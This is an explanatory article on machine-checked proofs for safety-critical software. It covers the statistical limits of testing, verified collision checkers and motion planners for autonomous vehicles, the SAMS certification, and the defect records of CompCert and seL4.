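# Machine-checked proofs for safety-critical software, and what happens if the prover has a bug

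## Why is testing not enough, and what does a machine-checked proof add?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as it should. Engineers write a specification, which is a precise statement in logic of what the program must do or must never do. They then prove that the program meets it, and the proof is machine-checked if another program has verified every step. Alan Turing wrote about proving programs correct in 1949, and tools to support such proofs appeared in the early 1970s (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020, *QED at Large*). The work is slow. The first correctness proofs for the core of one operating system took about 20 person-years.

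That expense is easiest to justify for safety-critical software, whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and the braking logic of a driverless car. Safety standards grade such software by how much depends on it. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, each safety function gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which determines how strict the evidence must be. For a function that runs continuously, level 1 corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 to less than one in 100 million. Carmakers use a separate scale, from A to D. Airliner designers work to a stricter limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

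### What testing can show

Software does not wear out. A flaw is in the program from the first day and causes a failure only when an input triggers it. Because the inputs are unpredictable, failures occur at random, and engineers can treat them as having a rate of λ per hour.

If that rate λ is constant, the chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). At a rate of 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in n hours can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 10^-9 per hour with the same confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours.

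| Failure rate to show (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One unit on test | 1,000 units on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, so its first failure would come, on average, after about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

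Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear in testing, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate the trend. They did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on the output. The gain from voting depends on the versions failing independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm that they do at such low failure rates.

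Slow systems are an exception. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can compress the whole test programme into 16 days. They can't do this for a flight control system, which reads its inputs ten or more times a second, or for a brake controller, which is similar.

### What the driverless fleets have shown

The usual benchmark for a whole car is the human driver, which makes the problem milder. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the rate that airliner designers aim for.

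*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means driving 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

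Fleets have since grown. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) put the company's autonomous total above 300 million by late October. Tesla announced 10 million miles for its robotaxis on December 2, though *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) noted that this may include human-supervised miles.

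One company has now driven the distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. That distance provides strong evidence about the more common kinds of crash. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the national human rate, one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with none would fall just short of significance at the 95% level. The mileage is also far below the airliner figure, which requires three billion hours, because 300 million miles at 25 miles per hour is 12 million hours, or one 250th of that.

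A large enough fleet could cover the 8.8 billion miles, but it would already be on public roads, and Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence that a developer could have before release. A contributor to a mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years. The software would also change during that time. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that the RAND inference assumes an unchanging system in unchanging use. Waymo pools its miles across software releases because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure a service's effect on road safety, but it gives only weak evidence about a recently changed line of code.

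Strigini nevertheless thought RAND's conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence of safety is distance driven without an accident. Anyone in that position therefore needs a different kind of evidence. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) similarly concluded that, for robots in general, testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure correctness or support certification.

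### A proof about five lines of code

A failure rate is in one sense an odd way to measure a program, because software is, as Butler and Finelli put it, "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". A proof directly addresses whether the program meets its specification.

Take a function that receives a braking request, x, and must keep it between zero and the strongest braking the car allows, max. In the programming language C it could look like this:

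```
int clamp(int x, int max) {
    if (x < 0)   return 0;
    if (x > max) return max;
    return x;
}
```

The specification is harder to get right than the code. A first attempt might be that the result, r, always lies between 0 and max. But a function that returns 0 every time meets that specification, and a car with that function never brakes. Adding that requests within the range must pass through unchanged still leaves a gap, since a program could respond to a request above the maximum with no braking at all. A specification that closes these gaps has one assumption, 0 ≤ max, and four clauses, which must hold for every x:

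1. 0 ≤ r ≤ max
2. if 0 ≤ x ≤ max, then r = x
3. if x > max, then r = max
4. if x < 0, then r = 0

The proof follows the branches of the program. Suppose first that x is negative. The program returns 0, as clause 4 requires. Clause 1 holds because 0 ≤ 0 and, by the assumption, 0 ≤ max. Clauses 2 and 3 do not apply because x < 0 ≤ max.

If x is not negative but exceeds max, the program returns max, as clause 3 requires, and clause 1 again holds by the assumption. In the remaining case, x is neither negative nor above max. The program returns x, so clause 2 holds, and the two conditions that define this case are exactly clause 1.

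Every integer falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers every input. On a machine with 32-bit integers there are 2^64 pairs of x and max, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to test them all.

The proof also requires max to be at least zero, an assumption that a tester could miss. Without it the proof fails, as it should, because with x = 3 and max = −5 the program returns −5. The caller must therefore supply a max of at least zero, and a proof of the larger program has to show that it does.

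A proof can also cover a controller that runs for any length of time. Suppose the controller starts with a brake command of 0, and in each cycle it adds some change to the old command and clamps the result. The command starts within range, and each cycle ends with a clamp, so by clause 1 the command is within range at the end of every cycle. This is a proof by induction. Being within range is an invariant, which means a property that every cycle preserves. Finding the right invariant is often the hard part of a proof about a real controller.

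### Who does the proving

A person can check the clamp without a computer, but real programs have thousands of branches, and people lose track of cases. They therefore rely on programs that find or check formal proofs, called provers, which come in two main kinds.

An automated solver works without guidance. The engineer's tool translates the program and its specification into logical formulas, and the solver searches for a counterexample: values of x and max, with max at least zero, for which some clause fails. SMT solvers, such as Z3, handle arithmetic as well as the pure true-or-false logic that SAT solvers handle. For the clamp, the solver finds that no such values exist, which amounts to a proof. If the engineer leaves out the assumption that max is at least zero, the solver returns a counterexample such as x = 3 and max = −5. On harder problems, a solver may run for hours or stop without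 an answer.

In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), people or AI systems build the proof, using as much automation as they can. The assistant turns their work into a fully detailed proof, which is accepted only if it passes a check by a small part of the assistant called the kernel. Ringer and colleagues define proof assistants by this division between building and checking, and largely leave solvers like Z3 out of their survey. Engineers can prove much deeper statements with a proof assistant than a solver can settle alone, but doing so takes far more labour.

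Ringer and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a small program that decides whether a piece of text matches a pattern such as "any number of a's, then a b". They first define matching with a few logical rules. They then write the function in Rocq, with a type that guarantees it gives the correct answer under those rules for every pattern and every text. Rocq can translate the function into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so that it can run. They acknowledge that they may still have made mistakes, and suggest relating the function to a separately written theory of such patterns and testing it on examples where the right answer is plain. Such tests help check whether the specification matches what people meant.

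### What "proved correct" means

A proof is always about a mathematical object, which may differ from the code in the vehicle. The controller described earlier adds a change to the old brake command and clamps the sum. With ordinary whole numbers, one can prove that a request for more braking never lowers the command. But suppose the controller runs on a small processor that stores integers in 16 bits, where the largest is 32,767. If the command is 30,000 and the driver's request adds 5,000, the sum does not fit. On typical hardware it wraps round to −30,536. The clamp turns this into 0, and the brakes release when the driver is braking hardest. The proof was correct for its model, a simplified description of the program that left out the size of the integers.

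Many of the studies Luckcuck and colleagues list are about models in this sense. For example, researchers described foraging robots as probabilistic state machines, or a network of traffic cameras as timed automata, and verified the description. Such work can expose a bad design before anyone writes code. A proof about code starts from the program text and a mathematical account of the programming language, including overflow, so it rules out more errors. It also takes more work, and it still doesn't cover the machine that runs the code. The next section explains how engineers combine the two approaches for a vehicle.

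"Proved correct" means "meets this specification, under these assumptions". The clamp's specification is the four clauses, so the proof doesn't cover a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as how quickly the function must respond. The assumptions include a non-negative maximum, a compiler that translates the C code faithfully, a processor that behaves as its manual describes, and a sensor whose reading matches the driver's request. If an engineer used a prover, the claim also assumes that no bug in the prover let it accept a false proof.

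## How is a component of a self-driving vehicle proved correct?

Engineers prove only parts of a self-driving vehicle correct. A proof of the whole vehicle would have to cover the sensors, processors, operating system and controllers, which Rizaldi (2019) calls "a tall order" in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. Most of the proofs so far concern where the vehicle may go and when it must stop. One of the simplest is about keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

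### A gap that looks safe

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to stay far enough back to avoid a collision if the car ahead suddenly slows or stops. It doesn't specify the numerical distance that a program needs.

An obvious way to check whether the gap between two cars is safe is to compare their stopping distances. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration b stops after v²/(2b). Suppose the car we control, called the ego car, is doing 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the car ahead is doing 25 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The ego car needs 56.25 m to stop and the car ahead needs 78.125 m. By this method any gap is safe, even one metre, because the ego car stops well short of the car ahead.

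But the ego car starts out 5 m/s faster. If both drivers brake at the same moment, the difference shrinks by 4 m/s every second, so the speeds match after 1.25 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk by 5²/(2·4) = 3.125 m. If the initial gap is smaller than that, the cars collide while both are still doing more than 20 m/s. Comparing only the stopping points misses this collision, because after 1.25 seconds the ego car would be the slower one and the gap would open again.

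A reaction delay makes the error larger. Suppose the ego car continues at 30 m/s for one second before it brakes. In that second it covers 30 m and the other car 23 m, so the gap shrinks by 7 m. The ego car is now 9 m/s faster, and the gap shrinks by another 9²/(2·4) = 10.125 m before the speeds match. The safe distance is therefore just over 17.1 m, but comparing stopping distances gives only 8.1 m. At a gap of 12 m, which is safe according to that comparison, the ego car hits the other after about 1.65 seconds, at a relative speed of 6.4 m/s.

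### Covering every case

Rizaldi and Immler (2026) maintain an Isabelle proof, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, that covers every possibility. It first accompanied a conference paper in 2016. They represent the ego car by a point at its front bumper and the other car by a point at its rear bumper. Each point brakes at a constant rate until it stops, then stays there. A collision occurs whenever the two points coincide.

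If both cars brake at once, there are three cases:

1. The ego car stops before the place where the other car began to brake. There is no collision.
2. The ego car's stopping point is level with the other car's or beyond it. There is a collision. The ego car starts behind and would end level or in front, and since positions change continuously, the two must coincide at some moment.
3. The ego car stops somewhere in between. There is a collision exactly when the ego car brakes harder, started faster, comes to rest first, and has a gap no larger than (difference in speeds)² / (2 × difference in decelerations).

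The example belongs to the third case. Rizaldi and Immler prove that in this case a collision can happen only while both cars are moving. During that time the gap between the cars is a quadratic function of time, and a collision is a root of that function. If the initial gap exceeds the limit for this case, the quadratic has no root. The condition about coming to rest first ensures that the speeds match before either car stops.

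In his thesis, Rizaldi adds the reaction time, which splits the third case into three. If the ego car has already reached the other car by the end of the reaction time, they have collided. If the ego car will stop behind the point the other car has reached by then, it is safe. Otherwise, he applies the earlier result with the positions and speeds at the end of the reaction time as starting values. Algebra programs can in principle find such formulas automatically, but with eight variables the problem appeared too complex for the procedure in HOL Light, another proof assistant. Rizaldi worked out the cases himself and checked them in Isabelle.

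The result is a checker, a short function that takes the positions, speeds, decelerations and reaction time and returns true or false. Isabelle accepted a proof that it returns true exactly when no collision can occur at any later time. The checker is therefore sound (it never approves an unsafe gap) and complete (it never rejects a safe one).

Rizaldi also compared his formulas with earlier ones. Several from transport engineering amount to comparing stopping distances, which is correct if all cars brake equally hard. An earlier proof about a cruise controller took the same formula as an axiom and made the same assumption about the brakes. That proof was valid, but it did not establish whether the distance was safe for cars with different brakes.

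### From a theorem to a program that runs

The theorem is about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but a car's computer rounds. Replacing the real numbers with rounded ones would void the proof, so Rizaldi represents each quantity by an interval that is certain to contain it. The sum of two intervals contains every possible sum of their members, and one interval counts as less than another only if its upper end lies below the other's lower end. Isabelle then generates a program in the language Standard ML that calculates with intervals.

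This version is still sound but no longer complete. An answer of "false" may mean that the gap is dangerous, or only that the intervals were too wide to decide. That is acceptable for a safety function, which should reject a safe gap rather than accept a dangerous one. Wider intervals can also allow for measurement errors, as long as they contain the true values. Somebody still has to supply an interval for how hard the car ahead can brake, because the ego car cannot measure this.

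Rizaldi tried the checker on recorded American traffic data. The ego car was travelling at 13.7 m/s, and another car was 20.4 m ahead, travelling at 11.8 m/s. With a reaction time of one second and the decelerations he assumed, the formula requires a gap of at least 15.6 m, so the checker approved this one.

A verified checker can screen plans from an unverified planner, including one based on a neural network. The vehicle carries out a plan only if the checker approves it. Checking a plan is usually much easier than proving that a planner always produces good ones.

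### SAMS: a proof about C code, with a certificate

Rizaldi's proof starts from a description of the cars, and Isabelle generates the program. The German project SAMS instead started from C code written by engineers, proved most of it correct in Isabelle, and obtained a safety certificate. *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (Täubig, Frese and colleagues, 2012) describes the work.

The SAMS software was for automated guided vehicles, the driverless trucks that carry goods around factories. A laser scanner on the truck monitors a zone, and the truck stops if anything enters it. Engineers normally define a set of zones in advance for different speeds and turns. SAMS instead recalculates the zone from the truck's current motion, in three steps.

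The program first calculates how far the truck will travel before it stops. Technicians measure the braking distance on straight runs, at least once at top speed, and the program draws straight lines between the measurements. This errs on the safe side by overestimating the braking distance at speeds in between. For example, with constant braking force, a truck that stops in 1 m from 2 m/s would need 0.25 m from 1 m/s, but the straight line gives 0.5 m. To cover turning, the program converts a speed v and a turning rate ω into a single straight-line speed, √(v² + D²ω²), where D is the distance from the truck's reference point to its furthest corner. A truck moving straight at that speed has at least as much energy to lose as the turning truck, so technicians don't have to measure braking in a bend. The program then adds the distance covered before the brakes take hold.

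In the second step, the program calculates the area the truck will sweep as it brakes. Each corner follows an arc, so the program encloses every arc with a few points and takes the smallest convex shape around all the points. Because the sensors measure speed and turning rate with some error, the program repeats the calculation for the four combinations of their extreme values and widens the result by a margin that covers the values in between.

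The third step turns the zone into a list of distances, one for each direction of the laser. If the scanner measures anything closer than the listed distance, the truck must stop.

Täubig and colleagues wrote the specifications as comments attached to the C functions. For the second step, the specification states that the arc followed by each point of the truck lies inside the zone. A truck has infinitely many points, so no set of tests could check this directly. They built a program to translate the code and its specifications into Isabelle's logic. Automated routines then worked backwards through each function, from the required result to the conditions that must hold at the start, and people proved the geometry.

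They proved 29 of the 39 functions this way. The program had about 2,800 lines, plus 2,500 lines of comments and specifications. The evidence for the rest was of other kinds:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The braking formula follows from the physics | Proof on paper |
| The C code computes that formula | Proof in Isabelle |
| The zone for one speed and turning rate contains the swept area | Proof in Isabelle |
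| The zone also allows for measurement error | Isabelle for most functions, paper for the others |
| The conversion to laser distances is right | Proof on paper, tests of the code |
| The main function joins the steps correctly | Proof on paper, tests of the code |
| No number overflows, and rounding errors stay small | Tests |

The Isabelle proof does not cover the main function, which is the one a vehicle would call, so it does not extend to the program's final output. Täubig and colleagues left these gaps, with the certifier's agreement, to save time near the end of the project.

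The last row describes the same problem as the 16-bit brake controller in the previous section. In the SAMS proof, integers can grow without limit and fractions are exact. Täubig and colleagues tested the program on the inputs that produce the largest and smallest intermediate values, and compared the results with those of a more precise copy. They also enlarged the zone to allow for a rounding error of 0.1%.

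The project took about 30 person-months, not counting the development of the verification tools. Two industrial managers estimated that conventional development and certification would take between 12 and 87 person-months. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the project did not take far more effort than a conventional one would have. The functions proved in Isabelle needed no functional tests, which saved some work.

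Discussing the specification also led the team to change the design. The original rule required an emergency stop whenever the truck exceeded the highest speed at which its braking had been measured. Trucks occasionally exceed that speed slightly, and stopping each time would have made them useless. The team replaced the rule with a cautious estimate of the braking distance at higher speeds and amended the specification to match.

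### Eight assumptions and a certificate

Täubig and colleagues list everything on which their guarantee rests:

| | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1 | Obstacles stand still. |
| A2 | The truck keeps the same steering angle while it brakes. |
| A3 | The rate at which the brakes remove energy depends only on the truck's kinetic energy. It never falls as speed rises, grows at most with the square of the speed, and is the same everywhere and at all times. |
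| A4 | The verification tools work as specified and never prove a false statement. Machine numbers can stand in for ideal ones. |
| A5 | The builder of the truck integrates the software correctly, and the compiler and hardware work as specified. |
| A6 | The program finishes within the time available in each cycle. |
| A7 | The true speed and turning rate always lie within the intervals given to the program. |
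| A8 | Once the scanner has discarded stray readings, its distances are correct to within a known error. |

The certifier, TÜV Süd Rail, reviewed all eight assumptions and accepted them for industrial sites. Some would be much harder to defend elsewhere. A wet patch on the floor would violate A3. A1 is reasonable in a factory if nobody deliberately steps in front of a moving truck, but not for driving on a street. The truck's manufacturer is responsible for A5 and A6, which the user manual spells out.

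Only assumption A4 concerns the proof itself. If Isabelle had accepted a false theorem about the braking zone, the truck could hit somebody even if all the other assumptions held. TÜV therefore had to decide whether to trust Isabelle.

The main argument was that Isabelle is designed so that trust in any of its proofs depends on trust in its kernel, which is small and stable enough for people to check by hand. Täubig and colleagues also pointed to Isabelle's documentation, its active research community, and an estimated two million hours of serious use. Engineers often cite extensive use to justify trusting uncertified compilers. Together, these arguments satisfied TÜV.

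The hours of use are the weakest part of this argument. By the rule in the previous section, two million hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1.5 failures per million hours. But that calculation works only if people notice the failures, and a user who proves a false theorem sees the same success message as one who proves a true theorem. The argument from the kernel is better, although Täubig and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the kernel by hand for this certificate.

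The kernel also does not protect against a mistake in the program that translated C into Isabelle's logic, which could lead to a valid proof about a different program. During a visit, the auditors watched the tools run on several examples and on functions from SAMS itself, which is useful evidence but much weaker than a proof.

TÜV issued a letter of conformance up to safety integrity level 3, the highest level used for safety at work. Collision avoidance for these trucks normally needs only level 2. The letter confirms that the project followed the process in IEC 61508, and that the analyses and tests gave no reason to object to the software's use. It covers the software component, but not any particular vehicle or the small demonstrator that the team built.

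### Planning a manoeuvre

SAMS can stop a truck but cannot steer it around an obstacle. Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues addressed that problem in 2018 in *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner chains together short manoeuvres from a fixed list. The published example uses three one-second manoeuvres: go straight, turn left and turn right.

A car never starts a manoeuvre from exactly the planned position or speed. For each manoeuvre, the planner therefore calculates a reachable set, which contains every state the car could reach from a small range of starting states. In the example, the starting speed may be anywhere from 19.8 to 20.2 m/s and the position may be off by 20 cm in each direction. One manoeuvre may follow another only if every state in which the first can end is an allowed start for the second, after shifting and rotating the coordinates. The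 plan is safe if none of the reachable sets touches an obstacle.

The goal is a formula in temporal logic, which adds notions such as "until" to ordinary logic. The formula requires the car to stay clear of both road edges and the obstacle until it is inside the target area. In ordinary temporal logic, "not in the obstacle" is a statement about one path, so Rizaldi and colleagues had to define what it means for a set of paths. They mark each term with a plus or a minus, and a minus means that the set and the obstacle have no point in common. Requiring only that the set not be contained in the obstacle could have made the proof worthless, because a set that lies half inside the obstacle would pass.

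In one test, a car five metres long had to get past an obstacle on a two-lane road. The planner searched sequences of up to ten manoeuvres and found a five-manoeuvre plan: left, right, straight, right, straight. Isabelle had accepted a proof that the search always ends and that any plan it returns satisfies the formula.

The steering inputs came from MATLAB, an unverified commercial program for numerical work. The planner's correctness does not depend on MATLAB's design, because a verified method calculates where the inputs would take the car, but it does depend on the part of Isabelle that generates the executable code. Rizaldi and colleagues say the example shows only that the method can run, not how many traffic situations it could handle.

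### A driving rule for everyone

The planner deals with one car and a fixed obstacle, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for cars that share a road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed RSS in 2017 and proved by hand that no collision can occur if every car follows the rules.

For two cars in a lane, RSS requires the rear car to keep at least this distance, or zero if the result is negative:

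d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case. During the reaction time, the rear car accelerates as hard as it can, at a. It then brakes only as hard as the rules require, at b_min, while the front car brakes as hard as any car can, at b_max.

The RSS formula also compares stopping distances. That comparison failed in the earlier example because the rear car braked harder than the front one. It works here because b_min is no larger than b_max, so the formula never relies on the rear car braking harder. The required gap is longer as a result. At the same speeds of 30 and 25 m/s, with a reaction time of one second, b_min at 4 m/s², b_max at 8 m/s² and a at 2 m/s², the formula requires about 120 m, compared with 17.1 m for two cars whose braking is known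 exactly.

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff (2021), in *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP*, redid the safety proof in Isabelle. They had to fix shortcomings in both the original model and the original proof before Isabelle accepted a corrected version of the theorem. They also extended the theorem from two cars to any number in a lane. In another paper, *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, they report a variant of the rules that achieves the same safety with smaller gaps between cars.

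The proof is by induction, like the brake controller proof in the previous section. Time advances in steps of any length up to a limit, and at each step every car has some acceleration that the rules allow. The invariant is that every car keeps a safe distance, whichever of the allowed accelerations the cars have.

The assumptions are much stronger than those of SAMS. Every car has the exact position, speed and acceleration of all the others, and never mistakes a car for a pedestrian. Every car keeps to its lane and moves exactly as its controller commands. Every car also follows the rules, an assumption that excludes most of today's traffic. The theorem is good evidence that the rules are consistent with one another, but much weaker evidence about how safe one car would be among human drivers.

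### Checking real software against a proved model

Autoware is an open-source driving system that companies and researchers use in real vehicles. It was not designed to be proved correct, and its control code is too complicated to verify the way Täubig and colleagues verified SAMS. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) instead proves a simpler model correct and then checks whether the real software behaves like it.

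The component receives a planned path, as a series of points with a target speed at each, and calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. Ishii's model allows any steering and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions, for example that the next point lies close to the arc on which the car is travelling, and that there is enough room left to reach the target speed. A theorem about the model therefore applies to any controller whose steering and acceleration meet these conditions, however it chooses them.

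Ishii proved two properties in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine programs with continuous motion. The first is that a car that meets the conditions is within the permitted speed range whenever it comes close to its target point. The second is that, as long as the car is moving and the target lies ahead, some sequence of accelerations will bring it there at a permitted speed. KeYmaera X passes its arithmetic to an outside algebra system.

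He then ran the real controller with simulated cars on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo, and recorded its commands. One simulator was simple and the other, AWSIM, modelled the car's physics in more detail. A script went through the recordings in short stretches, each ending at a target point, and checked the model's conditions at every step. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the stretches divided as follows:

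| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Conditions met throughout, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions met throughout, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Whenever the software kept to the conditions, the car reached its target. This held for every tolerance Ishii tried, in about 2,700 stretches in the simple simulator and 2,000 in AWSIM. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it establishes only that a suitable sequence of accelerations exists, not that Autoware will choose it. The zeros in the table are therefore an encouraging experimental result.

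Ishii concluded that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, because the conditions best matched the outcomes at these tolerances. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the share of stretches that met the conditions and reached the target fell to 64% in the simple simulator and 44% in AWSIM.

The proof gives no assurance for the remaining stretches, which make up between a sixth and a quarter of the total at the main setting. Ishii also left out of the analysis another 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM, which produced no recording because planning or control failed. The model limits acceleration and braking to 1.5 m/s², far below the braking in an emergency stop. The script ran after the drives had ended. Ishii expects it to be fast enough to run during a drive, but a car would then also need a safe action to take when the conditions fail,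 such as the stop that SAMS triggers.

### What runs in vehicles

SAMS came closer to practical use than the rest of this work, with a certified component and a demonstrator. The distance checker, the motion planner and the RSS proofs are research. Autoware drives real vehicles, but Ishii's monitor has worked only on simulated ones.

The best-known industrial case is NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers with the computers that run their driving software. In 2019, NVIDIA and the software company AdaCore announced that NVIDIA would rewrite some of its security-critical firmware from C into the languages Ada and SPARK, partly to make it easier to comply with ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, so proofs about it cover the computer that runs the driving software, not the driving itself.

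SPARK is a restricted form of Ada that comes with a proof tool. For each operation that could go wrong, the tool uses automated solvers to try to prove that it can't, for example that a sum never overflows or that an index never falls outside its array. For the 16-bit brake controller from the previous section, it would have reported that the addition might overflow, and the programmer would have had to limit the inputs or change the code. Engineers can stop once they have proved that the program never fails in one of these ways, or they can also write a full specification, like the four clauses for the clamp, and have the solvers try to prove that the code meets it. Proving only that these failures can't happen takes far less work, which makes it practical for large amounts of ordinary code.

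## Has verified software had fewer defects, and where did the remaining ones lie?

Verified programs much larger than SAMS have been in use for years, so their record can now be compared with what verification promised. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems, including compilers, operating systems, an airport shuttle and software for a nuclear power station. Two of the best documented are CompCert, a compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

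### A compiler under random testing

A compiler translates a program's text into instructions for a processor. The SAMS team had to assume that theirs worked. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, in Rocq, that the instructions it produces behave as the C program should. The original version had about 35,000 lines. Ringer and colleagues report that 13% of them were the compiler itself and the rest were specifications and proofs. Huang and colleagues put the effort at six person-years. Engineers have used CompCert to compile flight-control software.

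Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing CompCert and ten other C compilers with random programs, as described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. The correct output of a random program is hard to know, so they compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault.

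This works only if the program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, and 52 more for which a compiler may choose among several options. The program generator, Csmith, therefore tracked which memory locations each new piece of code could read or change, discarded any piece that could introduce such behaviour, and added checks to the arithmetic. Each program ended by printing a number calculated from its global variables, so a mistranslation would usually change the output.

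Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, and several were routinely used for safety-critical devices. Turning off optimisations, as programmers sometimes do to be safe, did not prevent 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM.

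CompCert also had bugs, six of which made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in code that the proof did not cover, in the front end, which first processes the C text. One involved the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert produced code that returned false because it did not treat the comparison as signed.

Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction's memory offset. As a result, CompCert could produce an offset of −44,432, which does not fit. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the instruction, so these two bugs did not lead to wrong programs.

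Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the optimising part of CompCert, though they found some in that part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to their reports of bugs elsewhere in the compiler by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find wrong-code errors using Csmith, after about six years of processor time.

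CompCert is smaller than GCC or LLVM, which may explain part of the difference. But the same tests found bugs in CompCert's unverified code and none in its verified optimisations, which size can't explain. A more important limitation is that Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so the result is weaker evidence for a flight controller that uses floating-point arithmetic than for one that uses only integers.

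### What is proved about seL4

seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel, with about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. An operating system's kernel is the part that has full control of the hardware, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. seL4's main job is to keep other programs apart, so that a fault in a car's entertainment system, for example, can't overwrite the brake controller's memory.

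The seL4 team has proved three main kinds of statement about it, though not for every processor and configuration:

1. The C code behaves exactly as the specification describes.
2. The machine code behaves as the C code does. A separate set of tools checks this after compilation, so the proof does not depend on GCC being correct.
3. The specification enforces security. One program can't change another's data, take its resources or read its secrets without permission.

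Published estimates of the effort spent on seL4 differ because they cover different work. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) gives 11 person-years for the first proof about the C code. Ringer and colleagues cite 20 person-years, which also includes tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 for the whole project, including design, documentation and programming.

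The first proof had 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of C, more than 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as large would take about 1,100 person-years, which helps explain why the team verified a tiny kernel rather than something like Linux.

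According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification in more than 15 years of testing and use. For ordinary software, Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. The foundation promotes seL4 and so has an interest in the claim, but the code and proofs are public, and anyone who found a counterexample could publish it.

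The unverified parts of seL4 are a useful comparison because the same project produced them. Developers did find defects in those parts, for example in the multicore version. Even in verified configurations, they found small defects in the start-up code and in assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

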